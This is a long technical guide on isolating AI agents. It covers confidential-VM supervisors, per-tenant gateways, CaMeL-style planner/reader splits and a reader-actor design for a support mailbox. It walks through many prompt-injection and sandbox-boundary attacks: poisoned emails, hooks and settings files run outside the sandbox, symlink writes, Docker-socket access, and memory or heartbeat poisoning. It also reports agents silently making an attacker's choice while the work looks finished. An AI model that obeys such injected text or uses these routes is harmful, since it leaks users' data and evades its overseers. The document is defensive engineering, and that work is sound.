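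Isolation also makes it harder for companies to monitor their employees' computers. These companies typically use endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors running programs and can raise an alarm or stop one that behaves suspiciously. When Cowork runs in a virtual machine, the EDR software detects one large process on the host. It can't inspect the programs inside because a separate kernel runs them.

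Anthropic offers administrators a log that is exported afterwards. It can help an investigator work out which files an agent opened or which customers to notify, but by then the data may be gone. The log also contains only what somebody chose to record. If the program that writes it runs inside the virtual machine, its entries become unreliable once an attacker takes over that machine.

A supervisor outside the sandbox can make up for part of this, because every connection passes through it. It can block a connection, and it can record the request, the decision and the credential it added. It can't monitor what programs do to each other inside the sandbox, so it might miss an attacker who spends an hour searching files before sending anything. A company that needs to monitor this activity can also run monitoring software inside the virtual machine, but an attacker with full control of the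 guest can switch it off.

The team's log should record the account that started each turn, the proposed command, any approval, the destination, the amount of data sent, and which credential the proxy used. The assistant should not be able to edit the log. If the log records full requests, it will include fragments of customers' mail, so the administrator also has to limit who can read it and how long the team keeps it.

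### Airlock and its separate supervisor

Airlock, the design by Abdollahi and colleagues, moves OpenShell's gateway, supervisor and logging into one virtual machine and runs the agent in another. Both are confidential virtual machines, so the processor and a small layer of trusted firmware protect their memory from the host's operating system and hypervisor.

The agent's machine has no usable disk or network card of its own. It gets files through one virtual device and network access through another, and the Airlock machine operates both. The firmware stops the agent's machine from sharing memory with anything else. Every file request therefore goes through a check that, unlike Landlock's, still works after an attacker has taken over the agent's kernel. The real credentials stay in the Airlock machine, and the agent receives placeholders.

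The researchers assume an attacker who can run any code in the agent's machine, controls its kernel, and may also control the host's operating system and hypervisor. They also assume that the hardware, the firmware and all the software in the Airlock machine can be trusted, and that the user writes a sensible policy. If those assumptions hold, the attacker can't read the stored credentials, connect to destinations outside the policy or alter the logs.

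Airlock also protects the earlier logs if an attacker takes over its machine. Each record contains a hash of the previous one, so changing a record later would break the chain of hashes. Airlock sends the records to Azure Confidential Ledger, which accepts new entries but never changes old ones. The ledger is a Microsoft service, and four of the eight Airlock researchers work for Microsoft.

A new encrypted web connection opens only after the service has stored a record of it. File accesses and name lookups go ahead before their records are stored, so the attacker could erase the last few seconds of those records. Airlock writes a record every ten seconds even when nothing happens, so an auditor can tell an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

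To measure the overhead, the researchers ran OpenClaw with the model GPT-6.1 Sol on 12 tasks, six times in each setup. In the baseline, all of OpenShell and the agent ran in a single virtual machine.

| Average time | Baseline | Airlock | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task, without the remote log | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | 7% |
| Whole task, with the remote log | 85.7 s | 95.0 s | 11% |
| Local work per task | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | 33% |
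| One local tool call | 1.04 s | 1.28 s | 23% |

The user notices little of the slowdown in local work because calls to the model take more than 70% of the time. Large transfers between the two machines slowed the most, to 51 to 70% below the baseline speed, and small writes that had to reach the disk immediately ran 35% slower. The remote log added 259 milliseconds to each new encrypted connection. An average task opened 14.6 of these, which added about 3.8 seconds. Some of the local slowdown may come from the setup, which gave the agent three processor cores in the baseline and two under Airlock.

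These figures are estimates because no commercial processor with the necessary Arm features was available in November 2026. The researchers instead used a small development board that imitates those features in software, and they expect lower overhead on real hardware. They leave versions for Intel and AMD processors to future work. They support their security claims by analysing the design, and their experiments measure only speed, so people still need to test those claims by trying to break in.

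Airlock also adds about 12,600 lines of new code. About 9,500 of those lines are in the firmware or the Airlock machine, which are both trusted parts of the design. A flaw in Airlock's file or network code could undo the hardware's protection, and Anthropic's experience with its own proxy is a reason for caution.

An operator can get part of the benefit today by running the agent in an ordinary virtual machine and the supervisor on the host or in a second virtual machine. This setup protects the policy, keys and logs from an attacker who controls the agent's kernel. It fails if the attacker also breaks the hypervisor or takes over the host, and Airlock needs special hardware to handle those cases. The ordinary setup is enough to start with for the team's support mailbox.

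Airlock's guarantees don't cover physical attacks, denial of service, or flaws in the hardware or firmware. The design reduces covert channels but doesn't eliminate them, and it needs an additional layer to stop someone from restoring an old copy of the disk. The most important exclusion for the team is misuse of services that the policy allows. For example, the supervisor would add the company's credential to a harmful code change and send the change to the repository. The log would record the connection accurately but wouldn't show that the change was harmful.

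## When do people or tasks need separate runtimes?

The supervisor would submit the harmful change because the assistant that read the customer's email is also allowed to submit code. The team can avoid this by dividing the work between separate runtimes. People who don't trust each other need separate runtimes so that they can't use each other's files, credentials or authority. A task needs separate runtimes when it combines untrusted content with powerful tools, even if only one person uses the agent.

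Splitting only by person or only by task leaves one of the two problems unsolved. If the administrator had a private assistant, the poisoned email could still steer it when the administrator asked about the mail. If the team gave mail reading to one agent and releases to another but let everyone message both, the contractor could still ask for a release.

### Separating people

An operator can separate people at several levels.

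| Separation | What each person gets | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | A conversation history | Tools, credentials, files, long-term memory and the gateway |
| Agents on one gateway | An agent with its own tool rules | The gateway, its configuration and, without a sandbox, the machine's files |
| Gateways under one operating-system account | A gateway process and its own folder of settings and history | Every file that the account can read |
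| Operating-system accounts, each with a gateway | Private files and processes | The kernel, generally readable files and the machine's administrator |
| Gateways in separate containers | Files, credentials, chat accounts and a network | The kernel, the hardware and the host's administrator |
| Separate machines | A kernel and, on physical machines, hardware | Outside services, and any credential that both machines hold |

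Separate sessions prevent mix-ups between conversations, but the same agent still acts for everyone. Separate agents suit colleagues who trust each other and want different tools. OpenClaw lets operators choose which pairs of agents may exchange messages, but an agent with an unsandboxed shell could remove that limit by editing the configuration.

Gateways that run under one operating-system account have separate settings but can access the same files. it-huset's third-party guide *Multi-Gateway Deployments* recommends this arrangement by default, for purposes such as keeping work and personal chats apart, but suggests separate accounts for people with different levels of trust.

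### One gateway per tenant

A tenant is a person or organisation whose data the operator must keep from other tenants. As of July 2026, OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* tells operators to run a complete, separate gateway for each tenant. OpenClaw calls each of these gateways a cell and provides an experimental command, `openclaw fleet`, to create and manage cells on one host.

Each cell runs in its own container with restricted privileges and has its own stored data, credentials, chat accounts and network. Other machines can't connect to a cell unless the operator sets up a route. A tenant who takes over the agent in one cell would therefore have to escape the container to reach another tenant's files.

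The operator has to close some gaps in this separation. Cells can't contact each other directly, but each can connect to the internet, and OpenClaw leaves outbound limits to the host's firewall. The disk limit doesn't cover a cell's stored conversations and settings, so one tenant could fill the shared disk.

Every tenant also has to trust the host's administrator, who can read the cells' data and replace their software. OpenClaw doesn't try to protect tenants from a compromised host. It suggests gVisor, Kata Containers or microVMs for riskier workloads, and separate machines with separate administrators for tenants who don't trust the same administrator.

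Separate runtimes need more computing resources and maintenance as the number of tenants grows. OpenClaw's *CLI commands* lists default limits of 2 GB of memory, two processors and 512 processes per cell. Twenty busy cells could use 40 GB of memory and 40 processors, although idle cells would need less. Trilogy AI's *[Deep Dive] From Multi-Tier to Multi-Tenant* describes a service on Amazon's cloud that gives every user a container, a storage volume, a set of secrets and a web address. Someone has to create, maintain and eventually delete all of these.

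People also lose shared context. If the developer explains the release schedule to one assistant, somebody has to repeat it to the contractor's assistant. This separation is partly the purpose of the split. Cells can't share a chat account either, so the contractor would have to message a different bot.

The team needs two gateways rather than one per person. The administrator and the developer trust each other and can share one. The contractor should have another, with a code-hosting account that can read the repository and propose changes. If both gateways used the company's main account, the contractor's assistant could do anything on the code-hosting service that the staff's assistant could, no matter how well the operator had separated the machines.

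### Separating the stages of a task

The customer's email can reach either gateway, so the team also has to split the work of handling it. Wang and Zheng point out that a single sandbox can't break up the lethal trifecta when a legitimate task needs all three of its elements. They propose dividing the task into stages with different permissions, so that no stage that reads untrusted content has network access or secrets.

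The Sandlock tool runs each stage of a pipeline as a separate group of processes with its own limits on files and connections. A pipe, a one-way channel provided by the kernel, carries the output of one stage to the next. In one example, the first stage reads a private file and the second converts the text to capitals. The second stage can't open the private folder, so an attacker who controlled that stage would see only the text that came through the pipe. That text is still private, however, and the second stage could leak it if the operator also gave that stage a network connection.

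Starting Sandlock adds about 15 milliseconds to a three-stage task. When the supervisor checks network traffic, a small message and its reply take 55 microseconds instead of 20. Both delays are negligible compared with a model call. In May 2026, Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of Sandlock's limits, including one in which a stage tried to read a folder that only another stage could open. All ten gave the expected result. They tested whether the rules work as written and did not include an attacker trying to break them.

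Sandlock limits what a stage can do but not what it passes on, so a hijacked reader can still send misleading text to the next stage. The developer also has to choose a sensible split, because Sandlock enforces whatever split it is given. All stages use the host's kernel, so Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM for tenants who may attack one another.

A reader that uses a hosted model can't be entirely offline. Either the agent loop calls the model from outside the sandbox, or a proxy allows that one connection. In the second case, the proxy also has to check which account the request uses, or data could leave through the model provider's other services, as it did in Cowork.

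### Removing tools before the first untrusted read

The team could instead keep one agent and drop its permissions when it opens the mail. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves when this prevents leaks. It compares each agent that follows a plan fixed in advance with a reference agent that has the same plan and tool rules, but whose model never obeys untrusted content.

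Let D be the set of pairs of secrets that an attacker can tell apart by watching an agent's messages. The agent is relatively secure if an injection adds nothing to what the attacker could learn from the reference agent:

D(agent) ⊆ D(reference)

Suppose an assistant may send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who uses an email to trick it into sending the calendar learns nothing they couldn't get by requesting a meeting, so this counts as secure. If the attacker also gets a password reset code, which the assistant would never send under its plan, the assistant has leaked something new.

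Dongol proves that an agent has no such leaks if software removes every tool an injection could call, at or before the first untrusted read, and never restores them. The result holds however persuasive the email is. If the assistant reads the email first and loses its tools a step later, an injected call can run in between.

In one of Dongol's examples, an agent regains its tools for each day's report while an old email is still in its context, and the email makes it send out the new report. In another, a session with an empty context starts before the tools return, which prevents the leak. For the team, this means starting a new conversation after each batch of mail. The assistant's files also matter because an injection that can write lasting changes can affect later steps without calling a forbidden tool.

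A computer has checked the proof, but it assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. It covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out a harmful change to the repository. Most importantly, it doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every step as it goes, which is how OpenClaw and most other agents work. The proof also doesn't measure usefulness, so an agent whose every call is refused would be perfectly secure by its definition.

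### The two-model pattern and CaMeL

The idea of keeping tools away from the model that reads untrusted content comes from the two-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses the actions, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content and has no tools.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns this pattern into a working system. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes the division of labour. For the support mailbox, it would work as follows:

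1. The administrator asks the assistant to file the overnight mail under the right tickets.
2. The privileged model writes a short program that fetches each email, asks the quarantined model for certain fields, and updates a ticket with them. It writes this program before anyone opens the mail.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
4. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the fields. The interpreter stores them as variables, with tags that record where they came from.
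5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy and allows or refuses the call.

An injection in the email can therefore change only the value of a variable, and the policy limits what happens to that value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives an example in which software sends an email only if its subject and body come from trusted sources. In a variant, an email containing secret data may go only to recipients on an approved list.

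The quarantined model should receive only the email. Dongol warns that an attacker who controls the model's answer can make it depend on everything in the question, including any secrets. If the question contained the deploy key, an answer that looked like a ticket number could encode part of the key.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark while completing a comparable share of the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) later found larger losses on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that several agents had to solve together. With CaMeL in each agent, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

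Most of the failures occurred because the model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. Some tasks need an extra step that is apparent only after the first result, and an ordinary agent can add it then. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the program continued without detecting the substitution.

The losses are greater when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the plan has to anticipate what will appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) found that such plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches in AgentDojo. The paper's version of CaMeL kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance.

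A less rigid design can also reduce the number of tasks a model solves. In *LACUNA*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) let a model write its program in pieces as the work proceeds. Before each piece runs, a compiler checks that it uses only the tools available at that point and returns the required type of value. On 392 customer-service tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% this way and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. The researchers call the two results "on par", which understates a gap of 14 points.

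CaMeL's approach suits filing support mail, because the steps are the same for every email, but not investigating an unfamiliar bug, where each finding determines what to look at next. The team could use a fixed plan for the mailbox and an ordinary agent for debugging, as long as the debugging agent never reads the mail.

### A reader and an actor for the support mailbox

The team can build a simple version with two agents, a reader and an actor. The reader receives one email at a time, in a sandbox that has no secrets and can connect only to its model. It returns a ticket number and a category. Software outside both agents checks the format, and the actor updates the ticket system using only those two fields. The team then deletes the reader's files and starts it on the next email with an empty context.

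The protection depends on what each field can hold.

| Field | Permitted format | What the format blocks | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket number | Six digits | Instructions, commands and web addresses | Name another customer's ticket |
| Category | Invoice, bug, account or other | Everything except four words | Send the email to the wrong queue |
| Reply address | A valid email address | Most instructions | Direct the reply to someone else |
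| Summary | Up to 500 characters of text | Long messages | Write an instruction to the actor |

With only the first two fields, the email can produce 4 × 1,000,000 different outputs, or about 22 bits of information. An attacker can choose any of them but can't fit a request for the deploy key into six digits and one of four words. If the team adds the summary, the attacker can put the original instruction in it, and the format check will accept it as ordinary text. Asking the reader to use a structured format such as JSON doesn't prevent this, because a JSON text field can contain anything.

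The reader must not hold secrets, because it could leak them through the same 22 bits. If the actor's automatic reply repeated the two fields to the customer, a hijacked reader could send out a 256-bit key in 12 emails. Checking that each ticket exists would slow this down but might not stop it.

If the summary is useful to people, software can copy it straight into the ticket. The actor's model refers to it through a variable called "summary" and never sees the contents. If the reader returns something invalid, the software should pass the email to a person and tell the actor only that the check failed, because an error message that quoted the invalid text would expose the actor to the injection.

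A fixed format doesn't guarantee that a value is true. The attacker can write a real ticket number that belongs to another customer, and the reader may extract it correctly. If the actor then sends that ticket's history to the attacker, it has disclosed private data without obeying any instruction from the attacker. Foerster and colleagues call a related attack branch steering. They placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan included closing cookie notices, so it clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's site. The separation between the two models didn't prevent the click because the plan permitted it.

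The team should therefore judge the actor by the worst that any permitted value can cause. If V is the set of valid outputs and E(v) is what the actor does when it receives v, then an attacker who fully controls the reader can choose anything in:

E(v₁) ∪ E(v₂) ∪ … ∪ E(vₙ), for all v in V

Some of these effects are easy to remove. Software can look up who owns the ticket and refuse the update if the email didn't come from that customer's verified address. It can take the reply address from the customer's record instead of from the reader. The team can limit the actor to adding notes and choosing a queue, both of which a colleague can undo. If the team later adds a "refund" category, an attacker can select it, so a person should approve each refund.

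This arrangement also limits what customers can get done automatically. The actor can't fix a bug that a customer describes, because it never receives the description. A developer has to read the ticket and decide what to ask the actor to do.

### Output from one's own sub-agent

A sub-agent can usefully isolate untrusted content and return structured facts. But Anthropic warns that trusting its output because it comes from the operator's own system creates a new route for prompt injection. If the main agent trusts that output more than a raw tool result, an attacker who hijacks the sub-agent gains that trust.

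Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one read a database of job applicants, and one sent messages. The user asked the agents to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. One database entry contained an instruction to email the data elsewhere.

The first two agents followed their plans because their privileged models never received the entry. But the coordinator put the summary in the text of its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated that request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the injected instruction and planned an extra email to the attacker. The data leaked even though every agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

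The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request one agent sends another into instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and data, which only the program handles. The interpreter rejects a request if any text in the instructions depends on a tool's output. The tags stay with the data when it moves to another agent.

They compared the designs on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 attacks for each model and design.

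| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With CaMeL in each agent, every successful attack exploited the gap between agents. Multi-CaMeL closed that gap and reduced the share of maintenance tasks completed by only a further 3.2 percentage points on average. The drop in successful attacks, from 0.5% to zero, is small, though, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection. The researchers caution that this may reflect the benchmark's attacks rather than general immunity, since stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model tested. The better reason to adopt Multi-CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on the model's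 own resistance to attacks.

In the current software, a variable can keep its trusted tag even when an untrusted condition determined its value, so the interpreter may let it into the instruction part. The researchers switched off CaMeL's data policies for these tests, so the results show that attackers couldn't add steps but don't show whether they could corrupt values.

A sub-agent's output also falls under the cautious rule that limits a turn to the permissions shared by everyone whose text it contains. The reader's output is only as trusted as the customer's email, even though the team wrote the reader's instructions and runs the reader on its own server. Passing the output through another agent doesn't make it more trusted. A format check can make a value safe for one use, such as looking up a ticket by number, but the number may still be false. A customer's summary saved in a ticket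 is still untrusted when the developer's assistant opens it later.

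## How can harm cross the boundary without a sandbox escape?

A confined agent can obey all the limits of its sandbox and still cause harm if a program, a person or another agent outside later trusts what it wrote. Any file it writes, like a customer's summary in a ticket, does nothing until someone or something opens it. Unlike a sandbox escape, this kind of harm doesn't require a flaw in the sandbox.

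Suppose the team's assistant may write only to its copy of the repository. Following instructions in the poisoned email, it adds a settings file to the project, and the kernel allows the write. The developer later opens the project in a code editor, which runs outside the sandbox and executes a command from the file with all the developer's permissions.

Let D be everything the agent can do directly and W the set of files it can write. Each reader r outside the sandbox acts on certain files, T(r), with certain authority, P(r). The agent's possible reach is then:

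R = D ∪ P(r₁) ∪ … ∪ P(rₘ), for every reader r with W ∩ T(r) ≠ ∅

This is an upper limit, because a reader that takes only a colour scheme from a file gives the file's author little power. An operator can reduce R by stopping the agent from writing such files, stopping the readers from acting on them, or giving the readers less authority.

### Project files that other programs run

The security company Pillar found this pattern in several popular coding tools. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 20 July 2026) describes seven findings in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity, and sorts the failures into four classes.

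| Class of failure | Product | What stayed open | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that permits whatever it doesn't ban | Antigravity | macOS features missing from the list of bans | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Project configuration that is really code | Cursor | An extension ran a Python interpreter that the agent had changed | Cursor fixed it |
| Project configuration that is really code | Cursor | File rules missed Git settings kept under an unusual folder name | Cursor fixed it in 3.0.0 |
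| Project configuration that is really code | Cursor | Cursor ran commands from a settings file in another tool's format | Cursor fixed it in 3.0.0 |
| Project configuration that is really code | Antigravity | The host ran a task file that the agent had written | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Command trusted by its name | Codex CLI | A Git command that normally only reads can do more with certain arguments | OpenAI fixed it in 0.95.0 and paid a high-severity bounty |
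| Privileged service outside the sandbox | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agents could reach Docker's background service | Pillar lists it as fixed, with one advisory for all three |

Google lowered the severity of the Antigravity flaws because an attacker would need to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository that contains an injection. That is a weak reason, since developers regularly use coding agents to explore unfamiliar repositories. Pillar lists no fix for either flaw, so Antigravity users may want to check whether one has been released since. Pillar sells software that monitors this kind of handover, so it benefits if the problem looks urgent, but the vendors' patches support most of its findings.

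*The hook was already in the workspace* (Cohen, 2026) explains one of the Cursor flaws. A hook is a command that a program runs automatically at a set moment, such as the end of an agent's turn. Cursor accepted hooks in Claude Code's format so that teams could reuse their settings. The agent could write a file defining a hook inside the project, and Cursor's hook engine then ran the command outside the sandbox without asking the user. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, the flaw affects versions before 3.0.0.

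Cohen recommends that a tool ask for a separate approval that names the command and the file it came from. He considers it safer still to run hooks in the same sandbox as the agent's other commands. A tool that supports a competitor's configuration files should also protect those files as strictly as its own.

NVIDIA's red team bars agents from writing to any application's configuration files, wherever they are. The ban covers hooks, the settings that start tool servers, skills (packaged instructions that can include scripts) and the instruction files that agents load at start-up. The user can't approve an exception and has to make any change by hand. The rule has to apply inside the project folder too, because a malicious hook in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies the repository.

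This rule is a good default, but it only works if the right files are listed. Cursor's protection failed when Git's settings had an unexpected name, and another finding involved the Python interpreter, a program that few people would list as configuration. NVIDIA therefore also recommends sandboxing the whole code editor, including its hooks and helper programs, which reduces P(r) even for files nobody listed.

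The assistant's repository probably also contains files that control what a build server runs after each change. The team should prevent the assistant's account from editing them. If a task requires such an edit, the assistant can describe it and the administrator can make it. This is less convenient, but build servers often hold secrets that the assistant's sandbox doesn't.

### Settings that load before the user agrees

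Many coding tools ask whether the user trusts a folder before working in it. This protects the user only if the tool ignores the folder's instructions until the user answers. Flaws that researchers reported in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026 show that many ordinary start-up steps can undermine this protection.

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe three flaws in Claude Code that they reported for the security company Check Point. In the first, Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder but didn't warn that the project's hooks would run as soon as the user agreed. Anthropic added a clearer warning in August 2025. In the second, a project's settings could approve its own tool servers, which started before the user had answered. Anthropic blocked this in September. In the third, a project's settings could change where Claude Code sent its requests,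 and the first requests, which included the user's API key, went out before the user had answered. Anthropic fixed this in December by delaying all requests until the user had agreed.

Sonar, which sells code analysis software, found another route. Nizry explains in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* that Claude Code queried Git at start-up, and that a project's Git settings can name programs for Git to run. Anthropic's first fix removed one of the start-up queries but left others that could have the same effect. Version 2.0.71, released in December 2025, closed this route and a related one through Claude Code's own project settings.

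Anthropic describes the shared remedy as waiting until the user accepts the folder before parsing or executing its configuration. Even parsing has to wait because it can cause an action, as the Git queries did. Anthropic advises developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and listening for local connections as they would treat a request from the internet.

In two flaws reported in 2026, an untrusted folder could again influence the decision on whether to trust it. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026), published in March, describes a version of Claude Code that read the permission mode from the project's settings before deciding whether to show the trust prompt. In April, OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026) described a project that could pass itself off as a folder the user had already trusted. Version 2.1.84 fixed the second flaw, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-40068*.

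Even when a trust prompt appears at the right time, a single answer may approve more than the user intends. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, from May 2026, found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI all started the project's tool servers as soon as the user accepted the folder. All four preselected acceptance, so pressing Enter was enough. A user who wants to read a project's code may not realise that "trust" also means "run its programs". The prompt should list the commands that acceptance would run, and the user should be able to open the folder without running any of them.

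The team's assistant runs on a server, where nobody might see a trust prompt. Its runtime should load settings only from a folder that the administrator controls, not from the repository. Otherwise, the contractor could change the assistant's behaviour for everyone by committing a settings file.

### Links that lead out of the folder

A symbolic link is a file that points to another location. A program that writes to `reports/today.txt` may therefore change a file elsewhere on the computer if `today.txt` is a link. Let W be the permitted folder and real(p) the location that path p leads to after the program has followed every link. The program has to check the second of these conditions, because the first can hold while the write lands outside:

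p ∈ W

real(p) ∈ W

The kernel applies limits such as Landlock's to the actual file, so a process inside the sandbox can't use a link to get around them. The danger comes from file tools that run outside the sandbox and do their own checking.

In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* reported that six coding assistants followed links out of the project folder. Several asked for approval but displayed the link's harmless name instead of the file they would change. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf wrote the change before asking, so users could only undo it. Augment did not ask for approval.

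Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their products between May and June. Augment and Windsurf's maker had acknowledged the reports but not announced a fix by publication. Anthropic rejected the report, saying the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz replies that approval means little if the prompt shows the wrong file. Wiz has the stronger argument, because even a careful user can't act on information missing from the prompt.

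Wiz found that Claude Code 2.1.173 and later warn about links. Anthropic says it added that warning in 2.1.32, nine days before it received the report. Wiz lists 2.1.42 as affected, though, so the earlier warning may not have covered Wiz's case.

A file tool can avoid the problem by working in this order:

1. Follow all links and find the real location.
2. Refuse the write if that location is off limits.
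3. If a person has to approve the write, show them the real location.
4. Write only after the approval, and only to the file that the tool checked.

The last step matters because a program in the sandbox could replace an ordinary file with a link while the user is still reading the prompt.

### Memory, instruction files and schedules

Sometimes the trusting reader is the same agent in a later session. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) explains that OpenClaw loads all its persistent files into the model's context at the start of each session, and that the agent can edit those files. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that three coding agents could also rewrite their own start-up files. If the poisoned email persuades the assistant to save an instruction in one of these files, the instruction returns in later sessions without another attack, even after the team has deleted the email. Colleagues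 can also contaminate each other's work through memory by accident, with no attacker involved.

OpenClaw can also act without a new message. Shapira and colleagues describe its heartbeat, a turn that starts every 30 minutes by default, in which the agent reads a checklist and does anything that needs attention. If the agent reports that nothing needs attention, the user sees no message. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) points out that the heartbeat shares a session with the user's ordinary conversation, so text the agent reads in the background can influence its later answers.

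In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such attacks work. They used Nanobot, a small agent with memory and a heartbeat like OpenClaw's, and hid instructions in emails, documents and other content. An attack succeeded only if the agent saved the instruction and a fresh session then acted on it.

The table shows the share of all attempts that reached each stage. There were 30 attempts per model through the schedule and 36 through memory, with five later sessions for each.

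| Model | Schedule: saved | Schedule: first session | Schedule: fifth session | Memory: saved | Memory: first session | Memory: fifth session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 93.3% | 76.7% | 70.0% | 66.7% | 44.4% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0% | 56.7% | 50.0% | 47.2% | 30.6% | 36.1% |
| GLM-5 | 40.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 22.2% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
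| GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

Models usually acted on a scheduled instruction once they had saved it. The effect barely faded, but there was little reason for it to, since the file and opening prompt stayed the same in every session. Real users ask varied questions, which might trigger a saved memory less regularly. The best models' results also rest on very few cases, since GPT-5.4 saved only one scheduled instruction and three memories.

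An attack with a low success rate can still cause repeated harm if it plants an instruction that the agent saves. If the agent has a heartbeat every 30 minutes, the saved instruction can run 48 times a day. If one email has a 10% chance of planting the instruction and the agent obeys it every time, the expected number of harmful runs in the first day is 0.1 × 48 = 4.8.

Planting rates depend heavily on both the attack and the software around the model. On Nanobot, GPT-5.4 saved 8.3% of the memory instructions in this study but 56.7% of those in *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which uses an automated attacker. In the *AutoRedClaw* test, GPT-5.4 saved 66.7 to 70% on OpenClaw, depending on the file, and at most 10% on two other agents.

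A saved instruction can also be hard to notice. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an imported note contains an instruction to name a different company as the recipient in expense summaries. Someone removes the note, but a later summary names the wrong company and is otherwise complete and tidy. Across four combinations of agent and model, saved rules from outside content redirected 59 to 76% of later decisions. In 56% of cases, the agent made the attacker's choice, completed the task and did nothing visibly odd.

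Those percentages count only cases where the agent had already saved the rule, and the first task explicitly asked it to adopt a workflow convention. Lin and colleagues caution against treating these conditional rates as the success rate of a whole attack. The result is still a problem for anyone who relies on checking whether the work looks finished.

Warnings in the prompt help mainly at the first stage, when an instruction is being planted. Xu and colleagues told three models to treat saved content with caution. This reduced GLM-5's rate of planting instructions through the schedule from 40% to 3.3%, and Claude's rate through both channels to zero. But Claude also scored 9.3 points lower on ordinary tasks, and Qwen saved more instructions to memory than before. When told they could delete suspicious entries, the models deleted none. Labelling the files as untrusted also made little difference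 once an instruction was in place.

Filtering an agent's summaries may not keep harm out. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, found that summaries of hostile messages could pass a toxicity filter and still make later replies more hostile. Cleaning the messages before the agent summarised them worked much better than cleaning the summary. The study tested toxicity, so it offers only indirect evidence about injected commands.

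Enforcing write permissions outside the model is the more dependable defence. A session that has read customer mail should have no write access to long-term memory, instruction files or schedules. If the assistant needs to remember something from an email, software can store it, along with its source, in a separate place that only similarly restricted sessions load. Changes to instruction files should be reviewed like code, and older versions should be kept so the administrator can restore them.

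*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) describes how OpenClaw can give a group chat's sandbox write access to the workspace, from which the owner's main session later loads skills. Instructions written in the sandbox could then reach the owner's agent. Giving the sandbox read-only access to the workspace prevents this.

The paper also describes a way around the rule that only owners may schedule jobs. The agent saves a note from an attacker's email, and days later the owner asks it to set up the daily check that the email mentioned. The request passes the permission check because it comes from the owner's account, but the job's destination comes from the attacker's note. The approval prompt for a new job should therefore show its full text, destination and expiry date. The job should run in its own session with only the tools it needs, and the egress policy should still apply to it.

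### Helpers outside the sandbox

An agent can often ask a program outside the sandbox to act immediately, instead of leaving a file for a helper to find. Docker, for example, runs a background service that starts containers on request and has wide access to the host. *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) covers the finding that agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could reach this service. The agents were still confined to their sandboxes, but the service could do things for them that the sandboxes blocked.

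The service is another confused deputy. Package managers, build services, cloud command-line tools, local databases, and local tool servers and plugins (such as the connectors that Anthropic runs outside Cowork's virtual machine) can create the same problem.

The safest choice is to block the connection. If the assistant needs containers for its tests, the administrator can run a separate container service, with no access to the host, inside the assistant's own virtual machine. For other helpers, a small program on the host can offer only the required operations and check every argument. A database helper might let the assistant look up one order by number but not run arbitrary queries. Each helper should have its own account with few permissions, since a flaw in the helper would otherwise expose everything the user can access.

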